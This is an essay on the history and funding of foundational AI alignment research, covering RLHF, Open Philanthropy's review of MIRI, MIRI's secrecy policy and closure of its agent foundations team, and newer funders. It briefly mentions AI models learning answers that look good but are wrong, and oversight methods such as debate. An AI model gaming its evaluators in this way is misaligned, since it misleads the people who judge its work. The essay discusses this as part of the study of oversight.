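
The older literature supports Christiano on this point. His 2017 paper lists studies from 2011 onwards that trained agents on human ratings or rankings, and describes its main contribution as making this work with large neural networks. Ouyang and colleagues also list earlier uses of human feedback in translation and dialogue, several by researchers outside OpenAI. The idea was therefore widely available, but this doesn't show how soon a company would have turned it into a product.

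If others would soon have done the same work, both its benefits to safety and its harms are smaller. One commenter concluded that the research therefore made no difference. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner matters a lot" and that most scientific work only makes things happen sooner. That is a reasonable answer, but he then has to show that alignment researchers made good use of the time they gained.

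#### Did alignment research need it?

Christiano worked on RLHF mainly as a step towards harder problems. He expected simple RLHF to fail when people could no longer judge an AI's work, because a model can learn to produce answers that look good but are wrong. One proposed remedy is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person find the flaws. Like RLHF, debate trains a model on judgements that are expensive to collect. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought such training was impractical, so they had little interest in improving it.

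He also thought that holding RLHF back would have gained little time, because people would have underestimated what language models could do and then invested faster once they found out. He thought this faster growth would have cancelled most of the delay and left safety researchers less time to study the stronger systems. One commenter replied that people could use the delay to agree not to rush. Such an agreement would have needed wide support, and in 2022 few people outside the field were worried enough to ask for one.

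The timing is the weakest part of Christiano's defence, as he partly admitted. Most of the methods he hoped to build on RLHF did not work well with GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with a model the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and he was wrong by a factor of about 100. Alignment researchers could have let others develop RLHF for commercial reasons and meanwhile worked on problems they could study with small models. Christiano called this the most compelling argument that his work had made little difference.

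## Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's research

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI is the best-documented case of a funder judging foundational alignment research. Open Philanthropy published its reasoning and many of the individual reviews, and MIRI published its predictions and replies. Paul Christiano, whose first paper on learning from human feedback came out the next year, helped Open Philanthropy decide how much to spend on MIRI's theoretical research. Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about the research but gave MIRI $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget.

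### How the review worked

Few people could judge MIRI's work, because MIRI was not part of academia and its research often fell outside any established subfield. Open Philanthropy therefore asked MIRI for five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. It also asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an extra researcher might contribute.

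Four technical advisors took part: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also reviewed these four results as external reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the funder's programme officer for AI risk, assessed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and why it might make AI safer. The advisors and grant-makers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

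The choice of advisors later drew criticism. One commenter pointed out that all four either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it, so they might share a blind spot. Another replied that Christiano had started out pursuing MIRI's approach and knew it as well as anyone outside the institute. Open Philanthropy acknowledged its own intuition that safety research works best when it is closely coupled with cutting-edge machine learning. A funder with that intuition will tend to prefer alignment work that is close to capability-relevant research, regardless of the quality of more theoretical work.

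### What the reviewers found

The advisors generally did not believe that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial for reducing the risks from advanced AI. Some thought solutions would help but would be hard to reach. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI roughly means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy concluded that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might support. It called this view particularly tentative, and some advisors thought versions of the research could be very valuable if pursued effectively.

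The funder also concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. Reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisors' discussion suggested that the reviewed output was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive. The comparison covers only a selection of MIRI's work from those 18 months, which leaned towards newer staff.

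One paper was an exception. In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar worked on a problem that arises when software replaces itself with a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Because of Gödel's results, the software can't use its own logic to prove that this logic is trustworthy. Fallenstein and Kumar arranged the logic in layers. Each layer assumes the existence of one more infinite set of an extremely large kind, and the extra assumption lets it trust the layer below:

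a statement proved with n such sets is true if n + 1 of them exist

A program that starts with ten layers can approve a successor with nine, which can approve a successor with eight. Fallenstein and Kumar built this into HOL, a system for proofs that a computer can check.

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the paper's outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program. One advisor called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but less promising than usual as safety research, because they expected future AI to reason mostly by rules of thumb. The other advisor rated it about as promising as typical safety proposals.

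*Inductive Coherence*, a forerunner of logical induction, fared worse. One outside reviewer objected that its algorithm takes double-exponential time, which means that the number of steps grows roughly like

2^(2^n)

This is 256 when n is 3, about 4 billion when n is 5, and about 10^308 when n is 10. The reviewer also suspected that no program could calculate how close an early estimate was to the final one.

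An advisor objected to the paper's kind of guarantee because a theorem about what a system will eventually believe is weak evidence of whether it is safe when it has to act after a limited time. The advisor preferred work such as double Q-learning. Q-learning, a popular way of training agents, makes them systematically too optimistic about their situation, and double Q-learning corrects the error in practical systems.

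The remaining published paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, is about making predictions when the answers arrive late. One outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof, and the other thought the paper added very little to what was already known.

### Why MIRI still received $500,000

Open Philanthropy thought it could defend giving MIRI any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The highest amount, given for two years, would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers and stop making fundraising a priority. Open Philanthropy decided against that amount mainly because it had doubts about agent foundations.

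Open Philanthropy's first reason for funding MIRI at all was that its verdict on the research might be wrong. MIRI had worked on risks from advanced AI for many years when few others did. Christiano, who had thought about the subject for longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. If the research was better than it looked, a grant could do a great deal of good, because traditional funders were unlikely to support it.

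Open Philanthropy also had reasons for the grant that had little to do with the theorems. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving an AI the right values as early as 2001, and the advisors and grant-makers agreed that it deserved some support for this. The grant might also bring more technical people into the field. MIRI was starting a second agenda, on machine learning, which Open Philanthropy thought it might rate more highly. Part of the money was a "participation grant" for the time that senior staff had spent on the review. However, Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI.

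Open Philanthropy chose $500,000 as the amount that would best signal this mixed attitude. The grant was similar in size to those it expected to recommend for higher-end academics, but it did not think MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs. The grant is therefore a poor measure of how much Open Philanthropy valued foundational research.

### MIRI's predictions and replies

Before the reviews began, Soares told Open Philanthropy how he expected outside reviewers to judge each written paper. He later published these predictions, with his replies to the reviews, in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016). The fourth paper, *Optimal Predictors*, was an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy.

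| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | Outside reviewers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither was very impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | One found gaps in the proof, the other found little new |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews, counting the advisors' |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Its only outside reviewer praised it |

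Soares correctly expected a cool reception overall, but he gave the most successful paper only a 10% chance of a good review. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. He later agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would have no time for the long conversations it thought they needed. If so, the reviews were weak evidence. Suppose that good foundational work gets a poor review 80% of the time and bad work gets one 95% of the time. After a poor review, a funder who began with a 50% chance that the work was good should lower it only to

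0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.95) = 46%

But a funder that accepts this argument loses one of its main ways to tell good theory from bad. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative except the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other safety researchers.

In its grant announcement, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and their criticisms reasonable. Its main defence was that *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* had led directly to logical induction. The first paper's method respects logical relations between statements, and the second's picks up statistical patterns in the truth of statements. The simplest ways of doing one interfered with doing the other. Soares thought that neither paper was particularly compelling alone and that this conflict was what made them interesting.

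Soares complained that Open Philanthropy had reviewed papers badly suited to the purpose. He had offered the conflict between the two methods as a single result, but reviewers received the papers separately. The funder also left out the paper he thought most likely to impress the reviewers, which solved the "grain of truth" problem of how agents that are learning about each other can all treat the others' actual behaviour as a possibility. Soares had given that paper at least a 40% chance of a good review, but it did not meet the funder's other criteria. He called the episode an honest miscommunication and said he should have explained his thinking more carefully.

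One critic thought MIRI should have submitted its best work by academic standards. He also thought that if someone who had worked with MIRI before was still unconvinced after 100 hours, the research was probably not very good. That inference is reasonable, but the outside reviewers had not seen logical induction, which MIRI considered its most important recent result.

Soares traced most of the deeper disagreement to two of his beliefs. He thought an AI smarter than people would be very hard to align without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI came first. He agreed with the advisors that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, but he used logic because it was the simplest setting in which to study reasoning with limited computing power. He thought double Q-learning was good research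 but expected machine learning researchers to do such work without MIRI's help.

Yudkowsky questioned whether mathematical difficulty was the right standard. In an email written before the reviews, he predicted that the techniques people could eventually use in a safe AI would have very simple cores. He expected that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

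### Dewey's assessment of the theory

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", the part of agent foundations that includes logical uncertainty, decision theory and agents that reason about similar agents. He thought it very likely that some of his essay would prove mistaken. He had found it hard to get a clear statement of why MIRI considered this research necessary, and settled on a short version of the argument:

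1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people will not be able to intervene in many plausible systems once they are capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers therefore need such an account to avoid a catastrophe.

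Dewey largely accepted the first premise. He also agreed that existing accounts of ideal reasoning, such as Solomonoff's learner and causal decision theory, were unsatisfying, and that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic.

Soares thought the summary was decent but rewrote the third premise. He meant that choices that seem small early in the design can make a system extremely hard to align later, not that every bug would lead to disaster. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security flaws decades later. Soares thought a project with a serious flaw would most likely either fail to produce a working system or end up with one that its developers could see was misaligned but could not fix in a reasonable time.

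Dewey's main doubt was whether MIRI's theory would give designers the understanding they needed. He put the chance that the theory would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%. He knew of no one who had used a complete formal description of ideal reasoning to design or repair an AI system. The nearest candidate was AIXI, an ideal agent built on Solomonoff's learner. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed.

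Soares replied that AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used, and he cited the work of Turing, Shannon and Bayes as better examples of useful theory. Another reader suggested temporal logic, which programmers use when several processes share the same data. They can write a rule such as "a process that asks for a file will eventually get it" and check their design against it. The rule describes only a small part of the program, but it helps prevent a common type of failure. These examples show that an abstract theory can be useful without describing a whole system, but not that MIRI's would be.

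The theory also had few strong supporters among AI researchers. Dewey doubted that poor communication or MIRI's position outside academia fully explained this, because researchers had taken up other problems that MIRI proposed, such as how to build an AI that accepts correction. He admitted that decision theory was an awkward case for him, because he was fairly sure that MIRI had made a very significant advance there, yet few philosophers had adopted it. He blamed social dynamics and poor communication. His confidence in the advance came partly from the absence of good objections. MacAskill and Schwarz have since published serious ones, so philosophers' lack of interest is now weaker evidence that specialists overlook good theory from outsiders.

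Given these two doubts, Dewey estimated a chance of about 20% that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, if they did relatively little other alignment research. He also thought it about 75% likely that other research was more promising, especially training AI systems to reason as people do or in ways that people approve of. Such training fitted existing methods and did not require a perfect model of human values. As Christiano had argued, an AI needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. Dewey therefore halved his estimate to about 10%.

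One commenter objected that Christiano's approach seemed better partly because fewer people had looked for its faults. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise and that many of their problems would also arise for MIRI. He gave his approach about a 50-50 chance of success and understood MIRI to believe that it could not work.

Dewey thought a 10% chance was enough to justify continuing some of this research, since other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether the theory mattered, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. One reader replied that if the research had a 10% chance of being essential to a good outcome, everyone available should work on it. The reply leaves out what those people could achieve on other problems, which was why Dewey had halved his estimate.

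### The grants from 2017 to 2020

Open Philanthropy increased its support sooner than it had expected. In October 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, about half of the institute's annual budget. It explained that a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction, and that it had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's research. It had also made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement of the institute's approach.

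The advisors' opinions still left the funder sceptical on balance, and more confident only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. One expert's enthusiasm had a large effect on the decision, which makes sense for a funder looking for small chances of very large benefits. The critic who had found the research unconvincing lost a $1,000 bet that the next evaluation would not be more favourable, and the money went to MIRI.

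| Award | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3,851,875 |

These four grants total $14.6 million. A separate $150,000 grant supported a project to retrain people for AI safety work. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), the 2019 grant includes money that Open Philanthropy added that November. A committee for effective altruism, the movement that tries to find where donations do the most good, set the size of that grant by combining its members' judgements.

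The same committee set the amount in 2020, when Open Philanthropy still saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before. The 2020 grant's yearly average was more than seven times the 2016 grant and more than twice the $1.5 million Open Philanthropy had originally declined to give. Its published opinion of the research had not improved nearly as much.

Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) records that the foundation paid $6,243,750, most of the last grant. The other $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later dropped its partnership with him, and other funders made up the difference. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the rest of the 2019 money would provide $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

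The four large grants were for general support, so they also paid for work outside agent foundations. For example, MIRI planned to use some of the 2019 money for workshops, internships and a summer fellowship programme. Open Philanthropy therefore spent less than $14.6 million on the theory itself.

### The 20-year condition in 2026

The advisors said that MIRI's theory was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI by 2036, though they did not predict that it would. The period they had in mind is now half over. People can still disagree about when AI will become transformative, but the most capable general-purpose systems of 2026, including large language models, are products of deep learning. It has therefore become much more likely that transformative AI will come from deep learning, the case in which the advisors expected least from the theory.

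The evidence so far mostly favours the advisors on the separate question of whether the theory would be useless in that situation. Soares had hoped that basic research could change which kind of AI came first, but there is little sign that it has. Companies train their models with human feedback and related methods, which are much closer to the research Dewey preferred, and logical induction is still too slow to run.

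Dewey had said he would become more optimistic if people applied this sort of theory to existing AI systems. Kundu and colleagues came fairly close by using decision theory to describe language models, but did not rely on MIRI's version.

MIRI worried that developers would build very powerful AI systems before understanding how they reason. Deep learning has produced capable but poorly understood systems, so its success is no evidence against that worry and does not show that people can align much more powerful systems without a better theory. It does make MIRI's remedy harder to apply, because theorists would now have to connect their accounts of ideal reasoning to neural networks that nobody designed to match them.

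The lack of practical results by 2026 also does not show that the grants were a mistake. If Dewey was right that the theory had a 10% chance of helping, it was likely to fail even if it was worth funding.

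## The end of MIRI's programme and the funders that followed

MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team in June 2024, when it had enough reserves for about two years of spending. Its leaders no longer expected the team's theory to be ready before someone built an AI smarter than people, and more money would not have solved that problem. Governments and philanthropists have since offered much larger sums for mathematical work on AI safety, but little of that money is for the questions that team studied.

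### Keeping results private

In 2017 MIRI began a second research programme alongside agent foundations, as Soares explained in *2018 Update* (2018). Its researchers wrote software to test their ideas about intelligence, much of it in the programming language Haskell. They hoped to find a way of building AI that people could understand from the start. By contrast, developers normally train neural networks by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a huge set of numbers and produces a system that nobody designed in detail.

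Soares described the aim of both programmes as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He was confused in this way at age ten, when he wondered how infinity plus 8 could still be infinity and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 shared this confusion, which students today avoid because later mathematicians worked out better concepts. Soares said that machine learning researchers did not use logical induction or functional decision theory and were not supposed to, so by this standard a lack of users did not count against the theory.

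He also announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

One reason was the risk that alignment research would also advance AI capabilities, which Soares explained with two comparisons. A computer might store the square root of 2 as 1.414, which is slightly wrong. With interval arithmetic, it stores 1.414 and 1.415 and guarantees that the true value lies between them. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing such a method would not speed up AI. Probability theory, by contrast, can't sort photographs of cats on its own, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought a successful theory of alignment could resemble either one, and that nobody could tell which in advance.

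He accepted that this danger would be smaller if AGI was close, because a new theory would have little time to influence how people built it. He didn't want to rely on this, since MIRI's researchers disagreed about the timing. But MIRI's leaders later became more convinced that AGI was close, which by his reasoning weakened this part of the case for secrecy.

Soares also expected privacy to make research faster. Some researchers had been avoiding whole areas of thought in case an idea turned out to be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. They would also save the time they spent explaining half-finished ideas. Other people could wait for the finished version, just as most scientists could ignore Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

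Soares expected the policy to cause MIRI substantial difficulties in recruiting people, getting useful criticism and showing donors that its work deserved support. MIRI could accept these difficulties partly because money had become less of a constraint. Axios covered the policy in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), which included a comment from Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI. He thought it useful that one organisation had tried this, if only to show others the consequences.

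One certain consequence was fewer citations, since outsiders can't cite work they haven't seen. For example, Soares said he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, which is about whether an agent that modifies itself keeps its goals. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and said he was not spending much time on papers.

MIRI's secrecy policy explains very little of the citation gap between *Logical Induction* and the transformer paper, because *Logical Induction* was public two years before the policy began. The policy may have prevented some follow-up papers. If ten MIRI researchers had each published one paper a year from 2019 to 2024, all citing *Logical Induction*, it would have gained 60 citations. It needed thousands to match the transformer paper, even after normalisation.

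### The private programme fails

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the private project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They had lost hope partly because progress was too slow given how soon he thought AGI might arrive. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he didn't know whether the project failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

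Soares was talking about the programme that began in 2017, not agent foundations, which continued to produce public work. MIRI considered two new frameworks its most interesting publications of 2020.

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and the rest of the world. A frame lists what the agent could do, what the environment could do, and the outcome of each combination. For example, a woman can take an umbrella or leave it at home, and it can rain or stay dry, which gives four outcomes. A theorist could also describe these outcomes by treating the woman's forgetfulness as part of her environment, and the theory relates the two descriptions.

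Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is for a reasoner whose list of hypotheses may not include the truth. An ordinary Bayesian gives each hypothesis a probability, and many of the guarantees about her later beliefs fail if the true hypothesis was never on the list. An infra-Bayesian can work with a whole set of probabilities and prepare for the worst of them:

best action = the action with the highest minimum expected payoff

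Suppose a bettor knows only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 70% of the time. A bet that pays $10 on heads has an expected payoff of between $4 and $7. She would rather have a certain $5, because the bet's expected payoff could be as low as $4. Kosoy said the framework made it possible to apply learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from data, to problems that had seemed incompatible with it.

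### More money after the failure

MIRI received its largest gift less than five months after Soares announced the failure. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (MIRI, 2021) describes a cryptocurrency donation from an anonymous investor, which MIRI sold for $15.6 million. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of this a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million the day before MIRI published the post.

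These two gifts total almost $20 million, more than the $14.6 million that Open Philanthropy awarded in its four large grants after the 2016 review. They would have covered about 2.7 years of MIRI's spending at the 2020 level of $7.4 million. Both donors had supported MIRI before, so their gifts may reflect trust in the institute more than a judgement about its latest research.

| Year | Donor | Amount | MIRI's situation |
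|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $903,000 | Research was the main activity |
| 2020 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $300,000 | Research was the main activity |
| 2020 | Long-Term Future Fund | $100,000 | Research was the main activity |
| 2021 | Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | $15.6 million | Leaders were looking for a new plan |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | $4.4 million | Leaders were looking for a new plan |
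| 2025 | About 350 donors | $1.8 million | Policy and communications came first |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, in matching money | $1.6 million | Policy and communications came first |
| 2026 | Anonymous donor | $2.9 million | Policy and communications came first |
| 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million | Policy and communications came first |

The last four rows come from MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) and total $16.3 million. MIRI therefore raised more in a few months for a strategy centred on warning the public than Open Philanthropy had awarded in its four grants. MIRI still supports a small amount of alignment research, but these donations are very weak evidence about donors' interest in theory. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, supported MIRI before and after the change.

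### Why the team left

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and turned to policy and communications in 2023. In its account of the new strategy, MIRI said it was more pessimistic about technical alignment research having "time to bear fruit" unless governments slowed AI development. In an autumn 2023 poll that most of its researchers answered, the median estimate for the arrival of AGI was nine years, though one researcher expected 52.

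MIRI gave the same reason for the end of its agent foundations team in its June 2024 newsletter. It said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. The leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or making it an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella. They decided it was best to part ways, and praised the team for "stellar work".

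MIRI's finances support this explanation. At the end of 2024, MIRI expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years and more than it had usually held when asking the public for money. McAleese later counted 10 people in MIRI's closed technical programme. At the $240,000 per theorist assumed earlier, they would have cost $2.4 million a year, so the reserves could have paid for them alone for more than six years. The change of strategy made MIRI's income less certain, because MIRI didn't know whether donors who had supported research would also pay for advocacy.

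More money would have helped only if more theorists could have finished the work sooner. In 2018 Soares described the work as largely serial, because researchers can't resolve some confusions until they have resolved earlier ones. If the theory needed six steps in sequence and each took three years, it would take 18 years however many people worked on it, twice the median time that MIRI's researchers expected to have.

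One reader of the newsletter had trouble reconciling the decision with MIRI's new strategy of trying to get governments to halt AI development. If theorists would need the time a halt provided, the reader asked, why not keep paying them? A MIRI employee replied that the institute still funded some alignment research and would probably fund more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations "in particular". He thought it was good that the work existed.

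His answer shows that time was not the only reason. With a long enough halt, slow research would no longer be a problem, so the leaders must also have thought other work more promising. Soares and Yudkowsky had concluded that people should not try to align a smarter-than-human AI with their present abilities. They wanted people to find ways to make humans more intelligent first, and to leave alignment to those smarter humans.

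In a note to the strategy announcement, one MIRI staff member disagreed with the priorities, arguing that research was the institute's greater advantage in the medium to long term. They wanted MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks, supported by experiments, for regulators. Outside MIRI, one person drafted an open letter against dropping the agent foundations team. He argued that future AI systems might speed up research and that theorists should be ready to use them. After talking to its members, he decided the team would be better off in an organisation that believed in the work.

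### Looking for funding

The team's members left to become independent researchers. The author of the unsent letter was helping them find a legal sponsor, and reported that they had not yet settled on a leader or a shared agenda. Another commenter thought they did not need a shared agenda and should start with an umbrella organisation for individual researchers.

Abram Demski had been out of work for a little over a month when he published *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He had spent much of the first half of the year discussing the team's future, and later applying for grants and looking for jobs. He had not found funding, so he opened a Patreon account, where supporters could pay him regularly. He didn't expect it to become his main income, but he liked the idea of being paid by people who already valued his work instead of repeatedly justifying it in applications.

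Demski planned to continue working on tiling agents, which he describes more generally as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. The answer would matter for an AI deciding whether to change itself and for people deciding whether to rely on an AI. The 2025 shallow review still listed him, so he had stayed in the field.

Demski also disagreed with the case for secrecy. He thought private research had gone considerably more slowly because it lacked feedback from outsiders, whereas Soares had predicted that privacy would speed it up. Demski wrote that people at MIRI assumed something would happen if they found a good enough result, but he never knew what. The private programme's slow progress fits his view, but the problem may have been too hard, and there is no public version to compare it with.

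### A donor and the large funders

In 2024 a donor who worked at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, which brings academics from other fields into AI safety. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he wrote that the large AI safety funders had moved away from agent foundations and interpretability. He thought they now preferred applied research, or basic research that helps with governance, such as evaluations. He gave only the minimum PIBBSS had asked for, so that other donors could judge the project too.

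This is one person's impression, but he was well placed to notice such a change, and Demski's difficulties that summer fit it. The trend he saw also affected interpretability, which employs far more people than agent foundations, so funders were not turning against theory alone. He admitted that he did not know how to evaluate speculative basic research and preferred to leave this to experts. A large funder without such experts could easily decide that funding something else was safer.

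He worried that PIBBSS itself was moving towards ordinary interpretability. Nora Ammann, who had co-founded PIBBSS and led it until June 2024, confirmed that its priorities had changed. After two years she was not entirely happy with its results. She had seen many attractive theories come to nothing because nobody could test them, and wanted theorists to develop their ideas far enough to make predictions about a real system. Her successor as research director, Lucas Teixeira, preferred quick tests on existing neural networks to MIRI's approach, in which researchers start with philosophy, turn it into mathematics and only then try to engineer something. But he thought MIRI's change of strategy gave PIBBSS a reason to support some work that didn't match his own taste.

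Another commenter, Adam Scholl, doubted that important new theories come from such quick tests. He found it hard to imagine Charles Darwin, Sadi Carnot or Claude Shannon describing their work that way. Teixeira replied that Carnot and Shannon had surely benefited from the practical technology of their time. Both can be right, since Carnot knew about steam engines but did not have to produce frequent improvements to them. The dispute matters for agent foundations because a theorist who must show results on a language model within a year will choose different problems from one who has ten years.

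### Mathematics with new funders

British government bodies became the most visible new source of money. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from public bodies, companies and charities. The project offered grants of up to £1 million for work in complexity theory, learning theory, game theory and cryptography. It also invited experiments on existing models, so the £15 million might not all go to theory.

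Complexity theory is useful for alignment because people will have to check the work of systems that can calculate far more than they can. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei analysed debate between AI systems in these terms. A human judge working alone in polynomial time can settle only fairly easy questions. If both debaters argue perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists now have to find out what happens when the debaters are imperfect. Evan Hubinger compared alignment proposals in this way at MIRI in 2020, so part of MIRI's old work would fit the new programme well.

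The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government created to fund high-risk research, set up Safeguarded AI with a budget of £59 million. Ammann left her post at PIBBSS to work on it. The original plan relied on formal verification. People would write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and state what must never happen there. An AI would then propose a way to run the grid, with a proof that a computer could check. The proof covers only the model, so an error in the model could still cause an accident.

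ARIA was therefore paying mainly for a kind of work that Soares and Fallenstein had left out of their agenda. The programme also planned to build software and test it in industry, so its full budget should not count as money for theory either. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit that then hosted theoretical research on infra-Bayesianism, still said it was "very excited" about ARIA's new funding.

Coefficient Giving's grants for Resolution and for Tsimerman's institute, about $170 million together, are much larger than either British programme. Irving leads Resolution, so complexity theory is likely to be well supported there too. A $10 million funding call in 2026 concerns multi-agent safety, the study of what happens when many AI systems interact. Game theory is the natural mathematics for this. Kundu and colleagues' experiments with language models in the prisoner's dilemma show how such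 research could include the question, from MIRI's decision theory, of how an agent should act towards a copy of itself.

| Subject | What MIRI's researchers asked | Closest later funding |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | When can software trust a proof about its own replacement? | Safeguarded AI |
| Complexity theory | What can a limited judge check? | Alignment Project, Resolution |
| Learning theory | What can an agent learn if the truth is not among its hypotheses? | Alignment Project |
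| Game theory | How should copies of an agent treat each other? | The 2026 multi-agent call |
| Corrigibility | Why would an AI accept correction? | Corrigibility Research Fund |
| Self-trust | Will an agent that changes itself keep its goals? | No programme of similar size |
| Definitions of agency | What makes part of the world an agent? | No programme of similar size |

Complexity theory, learning theory and game theory are established fields with their own journals, professors and standards of proof. A funder can ask a complexity theorist whether a theorem is new and correct, even if nobody knows whether it will make AI safer. Open Philanthropy had trouble finding such reviewers for MIRI's work in 2016. These fields also have many trained researchers who could start soon after receiving a grant.

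Self-trust, definitions of agency and the foundations of decision theory are harder to fund in this way. Progress on these topics often means finding a better definition, and reviewers may disagree about whether it is better. Soares complained in 2018 that AI had no journal or conference where someone could report being slightly less confused. He added that a good answer usually sounds obvious once stated.

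Researchers working on these subjects can still apply to smaller funds or private donors, and the large programmes may accept some of their proposals. But the Corrigibility Research Fund's first grants averaged $16,500, which would pay a researcher earning $150,000 a year for about six weeks.

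## What the press and the public noticed

Few researchers or funders have taken up foundational work, but the public has argued for more than 50 years about Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle involving two boxes. Tens of thousands of people have voted on it in newspaper and video polls. Roko's basilisk, a forum post about a vengeful AI, also became famous, as did a book by two of MIRI's leaders and the mathematics that an OpenAI model produced in 2026.

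All four examples reached a wide audience, so they can't show how often theoretical research does. Most of it probably gets about as much attention as *Logical Induction*, which a few specialist blogs discussed. The sizes of the four audiences also can't be compared directly, since a poll counts votes and a bestseller list ranks sales. The examples are better evidence of what interested people, which was often something other than the research.

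### Newcomb's problem as a popular puzzle

Martin Gardner devoted his July 1973 column on mathematical games in *Scientific American* to Newcomb's problem. So many readers wrote in that he asked Nozick, who had introduced the problem to philosophers, to go through their letters. Gardner published Nozick's response in 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*.

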